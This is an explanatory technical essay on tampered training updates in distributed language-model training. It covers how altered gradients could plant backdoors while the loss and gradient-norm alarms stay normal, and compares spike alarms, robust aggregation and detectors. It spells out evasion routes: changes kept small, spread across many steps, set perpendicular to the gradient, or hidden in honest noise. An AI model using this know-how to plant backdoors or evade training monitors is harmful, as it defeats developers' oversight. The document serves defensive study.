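# Tampered training updates that leave loss and gradient norm looking normal

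## What do training sites exchange, and what do operators watch?

A tampered update is a message in a model's training run that someone has altered before the training software applies it. The risk is greatest when developers train one model at several sites, because the sites must keep exchanging the numbers that determine how the model changes. Someone who alters those numbers could try to spoil the model or, more subtly, to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Operators of large runs mostly watch the training loss and the gradient norm, so a tampered update that left both looking normal would not alert them.

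Developers spread training over several sites mainly because few places can supply enough power for a very large cluster. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and NVIDIA tested splitting the training of a 340-billion-parameter model between data centers 1,000 km apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) names GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as further examples. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 processors in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 across several.

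### One training step at two sites

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, its parameters, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Training adjusts the parameters in steps. At each step, the software runs the model on a batch of text and computes the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a detailed public record of how one family of open-source models was trained, reports an average loss of 0.88 near the end of the largest model's first phase, or a typical p of about 0.41. The software then uses the loss to compute the gradient, a vector whose entries show how to change each parameter to lower the loss on that batch.

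In data-parallel training every site holds a copy of the same model and works on its own share of the batch. Take two sites with equal shares and, to keep the arithmetic small, a model with only two parameters. Site A computes the gradient a = (0.6, 0.2) from its text, and site B computes b = (0.2, 0.4) from different text. The sites exchange these and average them:

g = (a + b) / 2 = (0.4, 0.3)

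The gradient norm is the length of this vector, √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. If the norm exceeds a set limit, the software scales the whole vector down to that limit, a precaution called clipping. The K2-Horizon runs used a limit of 1.0, so clipping would halve every entry of a gradient with norm 2 and leave the one above unchanged. On the largest model, clipping occurred on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second. The log records the norm before clipping, so operators can still see an oversized gradient.

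The optimizer then turns the gradient into a change of parameters. The simplest optimizer multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters (1.00, 2.00) become (0.96, 1.97). K2-Horizon's developers used a more elaborate optimizer, AdamW, which keeps a running average of past gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. In their configuration, the newest gradient makes up a tenth of the first average, and its contribution fades over about the next ten steps. An altered gradient would therefore keep moving the parameters after its own step. AdamW's rescaling also makes the gradient norm a poor measure of how far the parameters move.

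Both sites apply the same change, so their copies of the model stay identical. Each step adds one loss value and one gradient norm value to the log. The largest K2-Horizon model, trained in a single cluster, went through 450,000 steps of about 33.5 million tokens each before its later training stages.

Even in the toy example, different gradients can have the same logged norm. The vector (0.4, −0.3) also has norm 0.5, but it pushes the second parameter the opposite way. The logged loss is computed from the parameters before the update, so an altered gradient can't affect the loss curve before the next step.

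In practice, machines exchange gradients in pieces. The default method for data-parallel training is the ring all-reduce, which *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) divides into two stages. Machines first pass pieces of the gradient along, each adding its own contribution, and then circulate the finished sums. Many messages on a link are therefore partial sums rather than any one machine's gradient. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) describes a common variant in which each layer of the model triggers its own exchange. Machines sum the gradients and then send out updated parameters, which takes hundreds of operations per step. Meta runs this kind of traffic between buildings, according to Li and colleagues, so both gradients and parameters cross the links there.

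Some systems exchange much less often. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on three supercomputers up to 7,400 km apart. Each site took 100 steps alone and then sent the total change in its weights, so 20,000 steps need 200 exchanges. This scheme is called DiLoCo. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a related method that Google DeepMind used to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over fairly ordinary connections. In simulated runs over eight data centers, the related method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for conventional data-parallel training.

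The gradient norm that such a site logs at each local step measures the site's own gradients, but the site sends a weight change accumulated over 100 steps. An operator who wants to monitor the exchanged update has to log its length separately.

### Where an attacker could stand

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), an early study of small alterations to distributed training, covers an attacker who controls some of the machines and one who controls only the communication between them.

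PyTorch's *SECURITY.md*, the security policy of a widely used training library, shows how someone could occupy the second position. The library's distributed functions send messages unencrypted and include no authorization protocol, and the policy restricts them to internal networks. An operator who extends such a network between cities has to add encryption and authorization separately. Without them, a person with access to the link could read and rewrite the gradients in transit, and the parameters too if those are sent, but would not have the training text or the operator's logs.

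If an update is altered while the sums are still being computed, every site applies the same altered total, so the copies of the model stay identical. Altering a finished sum on its way to one site gives that site different parameters from the rest, which a routine comparison of checksums between the copies would expose.

An intruder who controls a training machine is in a stronger position, with access to the model, the machine's share of the data and the keys to the encrypted link. Authenticating the traffic does not stop this intruder, who can also make the machine report a false loss. The machine's weight in the average limits the attack. If the machine handles a thousandth of the batch, any change to its gradient shrinks a thousandfold in g, but if one of two sites supplies half the average, a change to that site's gradient is only halved.

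Having only two sites also makes it harder to defend with robust aggregation, which combines updates by a rule meant to limit the influence of a dishonest minority. Such rules need an honest majority, and when two sites disagree, neither is the majority. *Sentinel* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a detector for training on untrusted machines, likewise assumes that fewer than half the machines at each stage are malicious. Its system divides the work by model layer as well as by data, so its machines also send each other intermediate results.

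### Spoiling a model and planting a backdoor

Ruining a model means making it worse at its task, which the loss measures. Baruch and colleagues found that corrupting a fifth of the workers could cut a small image classifier's accuracy by 50%, but they call this kind of attack "not very interesting". The attacker gains nothing lasting, and the operator can see that something is wrong and exclude groups of workers in turn until training recovers. In the same experiments, the researchers planted backdoors in small image classifiers without hurting accuracy on ordinary images.

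*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a backdoored language model that answers questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong city. When the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the planted behavior, and the clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts the model still gets right. A backdoor that pushes the attack success rate toward 1 without changing the clean accuracy is hard to notice from ordinary use.

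The same separation explains why a backdoor need not raise the training loss. Let p now stand for the fraction of training tokens that follow the trigger. The average loss is then

L = (1 − p) · L(ordinary text) + p · L(triggered text)

If the trigger never occurs in the batches, p is zero and the planted behavior adds nothing to the loss curve, however extreme it is. An attacker who alters updates directly does not need the trigger to be in the training data.

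Even when poisoned data does add to the loss, its contribution can be tiny. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor planted by adding 250 documents to the training data. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens each and made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters. One such document in a batch the size of K2-Horizon's would account for about one token in 20,000. If the loss on those tokens were 10 above normal, roughly what random gibberish would produce, the loss for the step would rise by 0.0005. The usual fluctuation in the K2-Horizon run was about 24 times as large, at 0.012, judging from one spike that its developers describe in detail.

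Planting a backdoor could still change the loss on ordinary text, since ordinary text runs through the same parameters, but experiments so far have mostly found that it doesn't. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text and compared them with clean ones. At the largest size, the backdoored models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean model averaged 58.3%. Without the trigger, the planted behavior appeared in at most 0.06% of samples.

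In both studies, though, the attacker altered the data, and the training software then computed the gradients correctly from it. The studies show that a finished model can carry a backdoor and look normal, but not that someone could produce such a model by tampering with gradients.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which 16 participants, one of them dishonest, fine-tuned a shared model by exchanging adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Honest participants picked up the backdoor from the exchange alone, without ever training on a poisoned example. In the worst-affected participant, the trigger produced the planted refusal up to 78% of the time by the last round, compared with a 5% refusal rate when there was no attacker. The defense tested each adapter with questions before it was merged, and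 the recipients voted on the result. This cut the average rate among the attacker's neighbors from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. Adapters are much smaller than the gradients of a full training run and easier to test by behavior, so neither the attack nor the defense necessarily carries over to full training.

### Why operators watch loss and gradient norm

The software has to compute the loss to train and the gradient norm to clip gradients, so tracking both takes almost no extra computation. Each is one number per step, which is easy to store and plot.

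Operators also adopted these metrics to catch instability. Large runs suffer from loss spikes, sudden jumps that may subside by themselves or ruin the model, and every wasted day on a large cluster is expensive. *K2-V2* (2025), which documents an earlier model from the developers of K2-Horizon, names loss spikes, gradient norms and parameter norms as the key signals for detecting instability. In the failing runs that *MSign* (2026) reports, the gradient norm jumped to between 10 and 10 million immediately before each loss spike.

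K2-Horizon's automatic monitor checked only the training loss, every half hour, and returned the run to a saved checkpoint when the loss stayed too high. The gradient norm gave little warning of spikes in that run. It carried information about a coming spike only in the last ten steps, when the spike may already have begun. So even for their intended use, these curves are better at showing that a problem has started than at predicting it.

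Other measurements would be more informative, but they take more engineering work or computation to collect. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* that engineers can't track the largest attention score, a useful internal quantity, in normal operation without rewriting low-level code or repeating part of the computation. They deliberately introduced a numerical fault into the training of an 8-billion-parameter model and tracked the pattern of its weight changes. In one run, that pattern became abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, while the loss and the gradient norm were both still falling.

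A model's ability can also drop while its loss looks normal in a run with no injected fault. Partway through the training of a 3.7-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model, scores fell by about 28 points on a general-knowledge test and 15 points on a mathematics test without any loss spike. Both scores had recovered by the next evaluation.

Unlike an unstable optimizer, an attacker might design updates to avoid triggering the operator's alarms. A tampered update could go undetected in four ways. The first is to be small enough to pass for ordinary variation. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested their detector against more than 75 attack set-ups, and it missed weaker attacks more often than strong ones. They argue that the missed attacks have a negligible effect on whether training converges. That is reassuring about sabotage, but a backdoor need not disturb the training objective, so training could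 converge with one in place.

The attacker could also spread a change over many steps, so that no single step stands out. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the backdoor's success rate stayed near the attack-free level for the first twelve rounds and then climbed sharply. Or the change could lie along flat directions, in which the parameters can move a fair distance with little effect on the loss. Finally, the change could be hard to distinguish from gradient noise, the variation that arises because every batch contains different text. In the toy example above, sites A and B disagreed even though both were honest.

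## What do loss and gradient-norm alarms respond to?

The alarm rule partly determines whether a tampered update could escape detection by any of these routes. Most published rules are spike alarms, which flag a step whose loss or gradient norm is far above recent values. They differ mainly in how they define "recent" and "far above", and in what the software does after flagging a step.

### Alarm rules in use

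One of the simplest alarms is in OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.stability_monitor*, part of the training library behind the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models. At each step, the monitor counts a spike if the new loss is more than 6 standard deviations above the mean of the last 128 losses, and it applies the same test to the gradient norm. With a mean norm of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, the limit would be 0.80. The monitor flags nothing until it has 128 values, and it only records how often spikes occur. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.optim.skip_step_optimizer* uses nearly the same test to skip the update.

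*K2-V2* uses medians instead. Its local z-score expresses how many typical fluctuations a loss lies above its recent level:

z = (loss − m) / (1.4826 · MAD)

Here m is the median loss over a trailing window of about 1% of the run, or 12,500 steps. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the losses and their rolling median. The factor 1.4826 makes MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. A z above 5 counts as a spike. In the K2-Horizon run, where the usual fluctuation was about 0.012, a spike was a rise of more than about 0.06.

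A few extreme values barely change a median, but OLMo-core's monitor includes every spike in its window, which loosens the test. A single value 100 standard deviations above the mean would raise the limit from 6 to about 54 of the original standard deviations for the next 128 steps.

The K2-V2 developers used the z-score to analyze the training run and a separate rule to decide when to roll it back to a checkpoint. The rule required every loss in a short window to exceed one limit and at least one to exceed a higher limit, so only wide spikes triggered a rollback. The developers had seen wide spikes hurt the model's performance on later tests, and they did not want to waste computation rolling back spikes that correct themselves. *K2-Horizon* describes its own version of the rule, which required ten consecutive losses above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. A one-step jump in loss from 0.89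 to 1.07 in that run had a z of about 15 but was too short and too low to trigger a rollback.

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes the training of a 300-billion-parameter model, also distinguishes narrow spikes from wide ones but reports a different response. When the software detects a spike, it skips the update and returns the data to a later batch. If the spike persists, the software lowers the learning rate.

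Kumar, Owen and colleagues (2025), in *ZClip*, turn the alarm into an adaptive form of clipping. They point out that a fixed limit of 1.0 works well when the typical norm is 0.8, but later in training, when the typical norm may be 0.2, a norm of 0.9 would pass untouched. ZClip keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the norm, giving the newest value a weight of 3%. When the norm is more than 2.5σ above μ, ZClip shortens the gradient to a norm of

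μ + (2.5² / z) · σ

where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean. The more extreme the spike, the closer the result is to μ. If μ is 0.2 and σ is 0.02, a norm of 0.9 has a z of 35 and shrinks to about 0.204. The running averages then take in the shortened value, so one spike can't inflate them much. Clipping changes a gradient's length and leaves its direction alone, so the optimizer would still apply a tampered gradient that exceeded the limit, only at a reduced length.

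Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, compare clipping methods after training by counting "relative spikes", steps on which the gradient norm is more than twice the median of the preceding 100 steps. With ordinary clipping, their 19-billion-parameter model had 38 relative spikes in 4,500 steps, or 0.8%. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) sets the limit at five times the preceding 100-step median. This limit flagged 4,089 of about 11.6 million updates, or 0.04%, in 32 runs of tiny models that all finished. The models and batch sizes differ too much to attribute the whole difference in rates to the limit, but even the higher limit flagged more than 100 steps per run on average.

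To compare the rules, suppose the recent gradient norms in a run have a mean and median of 0.154 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The 0.154 is the median in the CAST run with ordinary clipping, and the 0.03 is an illustrative value.

| Rule | Limit on the norm | Rise needed |
|---|---|---|
| ZClip (Kumar and colleagues) | 0.229 | 49% |
| Relative spike (Li and colleagues) | 0.308 | 100% |
| Stability monitor (OLMo-core) | 0.334 | 117% |
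| Five times the median (*Does the Mixer Matter?*) | 0.770 | 400% |

### What the gradient norm registers

Let g be the honest gradient and d the change that someone makes to it. The norm of the altered gradient follows from

‖g + d‖² = ‖g‖² + 2g·d + ‖d‖²

The term g·d is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries in g and d. It is positive if d points partly in the same direction as g, negative if d points partly in the opposite direction, and zero if the two are at right angles.

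Suppose d is a tenth as long as g. The norm rises by 10% if d points the same way as g and falls by 10% if it points the opposite way. If d is at right angles to g, the middle term is zero and the norm is multiplied by √(1 + 0.01), a rise of only 0.5%. If d is still at right angles but a twentieth as long as g, the rise is 0.125%. In the run above, a 0.5% rise would take the norm from 0.1540 to 0.1548, but the most sensitive rule in the table fires only when the norm reaches 0.229.

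In a large model, a randomly chosen direction is usually almost at right angles to g. With a billion parameters, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.00003, so the middle term is negligible. The direction that would plant a backdoor isn't random, but there is no particular reason for it to line up with the gradient for ordinary text.

The middle term can also cancel the last one, which is why (0.4, 0.3) and (0.4, −0.3) had the same norm in the earlier example. The change between them, (0, −0.6), is longer than the gradient, but twice its dot product with the gradient is −0.36 and its squared length is 0.36, so the two terms sum to zero.

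With a trusted copy of g, a defender can measure d. In the example where the norm rises by 0.5%, the relative error, ‖d‖ / ‖g‖, is 10%. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to find accidental bugs in distributed training software. In one case, a bug selected the wrong word embeddings when the software split a layer across processors. The loss and gradient norm stayed close to those of a correct run, and the losses differed by 3% only after 4,000 steps, which took more than six hours. TTrace compares the intermediate results of a single training step with those of a trusted single-device version. It detected 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework.

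Even two honest computations differ slightly, because computers round numbers. Jiang and colleagues estimate this effect by running the reference twice, the second time with inputs perturbed by about the size of a rounding error, and set a separate tolerance for each intermediate result. The reference also has to be independent. *Plumbline* (2026), which describes another method of checking training software, warns that comparing two runs with the same model code can miss a fault in that code. Similarly, running the reference on a machine that the intruder controls could miss tampering.

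### One number for the whole model

The usual gradient norm is computed over all of the model's parameters, so a large change in a small part of the model can have little effect on it. Suppose one layer accounts for 1% of the squared norm and its gradient doubles in length. The layer's contribution grows from 0.01 to 0.04, which raises the squared norm from 1 to 1.03 and the norm itself by about 1.5%. A separate norm for that layer would rise by 100%.

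Measuring a separate gradient norm for each parameter tensor, a matrix or vector of weights within a layer, adds little overhead. *AdaGC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a running average of each tensor's norm and clips the tensor's gradient when its norm exceeds 1.04 times that average. This takes four bytes of extra memory per tensor, and it slightly reduced total training time because it needs less communication than a global norm. In one comparison, there were no loss spikes with separate limits, versus one with an adaptive limit on the global norm.

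*EDiT* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a closer model for training at several sites. As in DiLoCo, workers train alone, here for 128 steps, and then combine their accumulated changes. Before combining them, the software measures the length of each worker's change in each module of the network. If the length is more than 3 standard deviations above that worker's running mean, the software leaves out the worker's change to that module. The extra communication is one number per module, which Cheng and colleagues call negligible.

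This test was designed for bad data, and a defender would need to adapt it to detect tampering. An intruder who controls a worker could report a false norm, so the receiver should calculate the norm from the update it receives. In a ring all-reduce, where messages carry partial sums, this may require a separate exchange. The test has the advantage of running before averaging dilutes the change.

Monitoring more curves produces more false alarms. If a norm were normally distributed, it would exceed 3 standard deviations above its mean on 0.135% of steps. The largest K2-Horizon model has 61 layers, so recording one norm per layer at two sites would produce 122 curves and, on average, a false alarm every six steps. Raising the limit from 3 to about 4.2 standard deviations would reduce the total false-alarm rate to that of a single curve. In theory, then, the alarm on each curve would be only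 modestly less sensitive.

Real norms don't follow the bell curve closely. Kumar and colleagues found that norms from early in training failed a test for it and norms from a later stretch only just passed. High values are more common than the bell curve implies, at least early on, so a defender should set limits from the norms of comparable honest runs. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) does this in small models learning modular arithmetic, setting limits on one set of runs to cap the false-alarm rate and testing them on others. A rule based on the roughness of the loss, meaning its step-to-step fluctuation relative to its overall variation, gave advance warning of every spike in the new runs. The loss can evidently carry useful information besides its height, though spikes in such small models may be easier to anticipate than spikes in a large run,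 and tampering may be harder still to detect.

Even with a separate norm for each layer, a change perpendicular to a layer's gradient and a tenth as long raises that layer's norm by only 0.5%.

### Alarms for high values only

All the live alarms above flag values that are too high, because their designers wanted to catch diverging training. None of them flags a gradient that suddenly shrinks, even though adding a change that points against the honest gradient can cause this.

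Unusually small gradients can signal serious trouble. *Mean Mode Screaming* (Lu, 2026) describes a 400-layer image-generating model whose training collapsed. The global gradient norm spiked first. The gradients of the query and key weights, which determine what each part of the input attends to, then fell by a factor of about 10,000, and the model did not recover. An alarm for high values would have caught the spike but not the fall that followed.

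The system that Cheng and colleagues describe gives shorter updates more influence. It weights each worker's update by e to the power of minus its length, so that very long updates count for less. If two workers send updates with lengths of 0.5 and 1.0, the first gets 62% of the weight. An abnormally short update would pass the anomaly test and then count for more than the honest ones.

The remedy is a two-sided test, which also raises an alarm when the value is unusually low. If the values follow a bell curve, adding a lower limit doubles the false alarms, and moving both limits from 3 to 3.2 standard deviations cancels the increase. But a lower limit as far below the mean as the upper limit is above it may not work. In the table's example, 6 standard deviations below the mean is −0.026, and a norm can't be negative, so the lower alarm would never go off. Setting the lower limit at a fraction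 of the recent median, such as half, or testing the logarithm of the norm avoids this problem.

### Baselines that move with the run

A rolling baseline lets an alarm adapt as training progresses, but it also adapts to changes the operator would want to know about. Suppose the gradient norm climbs in a straight line. Over a window of 128 steps, the mean equals the value from 64.5 steps earlier, and the standard deviation equals about 37 steps' worth of climb. However steep the line is, each new value is about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so OLMo-core's limit of 6 standard deviations would never flag it. A person looking at the plot would notice a steep climb but could mistake a shallow one for ordinary training.

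Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their method, which may be less effective against "systematic, cumulative, or gradient-invisible failure modes", such as rounding errors that build up over time and silent software bugs.

An operator can avoid this weakness by comparing later values with a fixed reference window, a stretch of training known to be healthy. However, untampered runs drift too, and any drift can set off the alarm. In the *K2-V2* run, the gradient norm rose until about halfway through training and then declined, a pattern its developers could not fully explain.

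The *K2-Horizon* monitor uses fixed loss values as its limits. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of the first phase. When the developers changed the mix of training data for the second phase, the average rose to 1.10, then fell to 0.98 by the end of that phase. If the lower limit had stayed at 0.97, normal losses would have exceeded it on average throughout the second phase. The operator has to reset fixed limits at every planned change of this kind, and should record the reason so that a reset doesn't hide an unplanned change.

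Another run can provide the reference. Four of the K2-Horizon models, from 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, trained on the same collection of text with settings scaled to their size. When the developers divided each model's loss by its final value, the four curves were nearly identical. A small, closely guarded run could therefore show what shape a larger run's loss curve should have. The operator would have to predict the larger run's final loss while it is still going, and any error in the prediction would look like drift. A defender can also use tests that add up small deviations over time, but these take longer to raise an alarm.

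### Losses from before the update

The gradient norm measures the gradient that the optimizer is about to apply, while the logged loss is computed before the update. OLMo-core's step-skipping optimizer receives both numbers before each step, so its norm test can stop an abnormal gradient, but its loss test can't detect any harm that the update would do. That harm may take several steps to show. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) tracked how far the squared gradients in one layer exceeded the optimizer's running average of them. In one model, 13 of 15 loss spikes came one to eight steps after a jump in this measure.

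An operator could shorten the delay by computing the loss on the same fixed text just before and just after an update. This also removes the variation from using a different batch at each step. Each check takes two extra passes through the model, so checking a small sample at intervals is more practical than checking a full batch at every step. Honest updates will sometimes raise the loss on a small sample too, so the alarm still needs a tolerance. If the sample doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger, the check can detect only side effects on ordinary text.

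The delay also affects how far to roll back. The automatic rules in *K2-V2* and *K2-Horizon* return to the last checkpoint before the first flagged step, but that checkpoint may already contain the cause. *K2-Horizon* describes one episode in which the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555, and the software resumed from step 199,500. Of the next six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there. The run passed that point only after engineers returned it to step 196,000, and more spikes followed later. Nothing suggests tampering in this case, but an operator who discovered an altered update after the fact would face the same problem. The K2-Horizon developers saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and gradually deleted most of the older ones, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps. With that schedule, undoing an old change could mean repeating up to 5,000 steps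 of honest training from before the change, as well as everything after it.

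## How large a change could pass as ordinary variation in one step?

Loss and gradient-norm alarms compare a run with its own past. A defender who receives a separate update from each site can also compare the sites with one another at the same step, before the software averages their updates. But updates from honest sites also differ. In the two-site example, the honest gradients (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4) were 0.45 apart, almost as much as the norm of their average, 0.5. The defender has to tolerate gaps of that size, so an attacker can hide changes that stay within that tolerance.

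Suppose site i sends G + eᵢ, where G is the true gradient over all the training data and eᵢ is the gradient noise from that site's batch. If someone adds a change d, the site's apparent noise becomes eᵢ + d. The defender can't observe eᵢ separately, so the change passes whenever eᵢ + d looks like noise an honest site could produce.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Plain averaging gives no protection against large changes. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no rule based on a weighted sum of the updates tolerates even one "Byzantine" worker, meaning one that may send anything at all. Robust aggregation therefore combines the updates in other ways.

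Suppose five workers each report the gradient for one parameter. Four honest ones send 0.38, 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42, and the fifth sends 5. The average is 1.32, far from any honest value, but the median is 0.41. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, is also 0.41. Whatever the fifth worker sends, the median stays between 0.40 and 0.41 and the trimmed mean between 0.397 and 0.41, so the spread of the honest values limits that worker's influence.

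In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), Yin, Chen and colleagues analyzed both rules, applying them to each parameter separately. Their analysis assumes that all workers draw their data from the same distribution, that the gradients have limited variance and that fewer than half the workers are dishonest. The trimmed mean also has to drop at least as many values at each end as there are dishonest workers.

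Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole vectors. With n workers, up to f of them dishonest, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors. It then applies only the update with the lowest total. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 workers, which means five if one may be dishonest.

Krum's proof also requires the honest updates to be close together. According to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), the variance of an honest gradient, multiplied by a constant that depends on the total number of workers and the number of dishonest ones, must be less than the squared length of the true gradient. For five workers with one dishonest, the constant is 18, so the typical noise must be less than about 24% of the true gradient's length. For 51 workers with 12 dishonest, the constant is about 551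 and the limit is about 4%. To meet these limits, each worker's batch would have to be more than 18 times the gradient noise scale in the first case and 551 times in the second. The gradient noise scale is the batch size at which the noise is about as large as the true gradient.

Better rules can't remove the attacker's room entirely. For problems with a single bowl-shaped minimum, Yin and colleagues show that no method can guarantee an error smaller than roughly

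(1/√n) · (α + 1/√m)

where n is now the number of examples per worker, m is the number of workers and α is the dishonest share. The 1/√m term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as workers are added, but α does not shrink. With 100 workers, 10 of them dishonest, the two terms are equal. With 10,000 workers and the same dishonest share, α is ten times the other term.

*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that MultiKrum, a version of Krum that averages several of the best-scoring updates, is robust. "Robust" here means that the error stays within a fixed multiple of the spread among honest updates, so a change smaller than that spread may still get through.

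### Small changes that did large harm

Baruch and colleagues showed in 2019 that harmful updates can stay within the spread of honest ones, although most early defenses assumed they must lie far from them. Their experiment with a fifth of the workers corrupt used CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The classifier reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack, and the drops below are relative to that figure.

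| Rule | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to choose a set of updates, then takes their trimmed mean. Krum, trimmed mean and Bulyan all did worse than no defense.

If one parameter's gradient has standard deviation σ across honest workers, the average over 51 workers has a standard deviation of only σ/√51, or 0.14σ. A shift that is ordinary for one worker can therefore be large for the average. If 12 of the 51 workers shift their values by σ in the same direction, the average moves by 0.24σ, about 1.7 times its usual variation. The median can move by up to about 0.4σ, because adding 12 values on one side moves the middle position further out among the honest values. Enormous values from those 12 workers would move the median no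 further, but would make the average useless. The median therefore limits the effect of a large change, but a small change can move it more than it moves the average.

Krum also has trouble because a tampered update can be barely farther from the honest updates than they are from each other. If a million parameters each vary independently by σ, two honest updates are typically about 1,414σ apart. Changing 10,000 of those parameters by σ each would raise the distance to about 1,418σ, an increase of 0.25%. Krum also applies one worker's update without averaging it with the others, so a bad choice is not diluted. With 5% of the workers corrupt, accuracy under Krum fell by a third.

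In the same paper, the backdoor lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, although the paper's summary describes no loss. The trigger worked on 81% to 95% of images, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 59.6% to between 51.9% and 55.6%. The loss was smaller on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the three robust rules let through a backdoor that worked almost every time and ordinary accuracy fell only from 96.1% to about 95.3%. In the published version, Baruch and colleagues also acknowledge a loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes.

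The CIFAR-10 backdoor failed under plain averaging. Only 7.3% of triggered images received the planted label, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by half a point. Large runs normally use averaging too, but it protects them by diluting the attacker's contribution, so the protection weakens as the attacker's share of the batch grows. In a separate MNIST experiment with larger changes, the backdoor worked on every triggered image under plain averaging, and accuracy on ordinary images was 95.6%.

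### From image classifiers to language models

The MNIST classifier had about 80,000 parameters and the CIFAR-10 classifier about a million. In a published review of the paper by Baruch and colleagues, one reviewer called the experiments oversimplified, with three models on small datasets and one fixed arrangement of workers. The success rates and accuracy losses are weak evidence of how the attack would affect a language model with billions of parameters, a different optimizer and far larger batches.

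The statistical argument carries over better because it depends on how much honest workers disagree, not on what the model does. When the researchers shifted every worker's values by half a standard deviation, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10. They expected the larger drop on CIFAR-10 because workers disagree more on that harder task, which makes half a standard deviation a larger change.

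It is unclear whether a large language model would be more or less exposed. A site that averages its gradient over millions of tokens has much less noise in which to hide a change than a worker with a small batch of images, but the model has many more parameters over which to spread the change. Sites may also train on different mixtures of text. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fixing by Mixing* that a server can then confuse a dishonest worker with an honest one whose data are unusual. To reduce the spread among honest updates, they replace each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbors, counting itself, before applying a robust rule.

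Direct tests of robust aggregation in language-model training are still small. Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, trained a 38-million-parameter model on short stories under four attacks. Their method kept a running average of each worker's gradients and combined these averages with a robust rule. Under attack, the model predicted text better when they used this method with Muon, a recent optimizer, than with the simpler optimizers they tested. They measured the quality of ordinary predictions, which a backdoor could leave intact.

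### Comparing signals with their recent history

A running average helps because much of the noise cancels over several steps. Sentinel, a detector by Dolatabadi and colleagues, uses this idea on models of up to 4 billion parameters. Its trusted "verifier" machines inspect the intermediate results that pass forward between the model's layers and the corresponding gradients that pass back. They don't check the averaged gradients that sites exchange in data-parallel training.

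Each verifier keeps a running average of the signals from all the workers at one stage of the model:

new average = β · old average + (1 − β) · mean of this step's signals

In the main experiments β was 0.9 for intermediate results and 0.8 for gradients, so the averages mostly reflected the last five to ten steps. The first 1,000 training steps used only honest workers, to set a baseline. The verifier then measured how far each worker's signal was from the running average in four ways: the mean absolute difference, a normalized squared distance, the share of entries with the opposite sign, and a comparison of the distributions of values.

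The thresholds come from the recent distances of workers that passed the test. The verifier flags a worker if its distance differs from the median by more than k times the interquartile range, which is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If the distances followed a bell curve, the conventional k of 1.5 would flag about 4.3% of honest values, or five or six of 128 workers per step for each measure. The software therefore adjusts k to meet a target such as a 1% false-positive rate, which would require a k of about 1.9 on a bell curve. A worker is banned after five violations, or immediately for an extreme one, and a long run of clean steps reduces the count.

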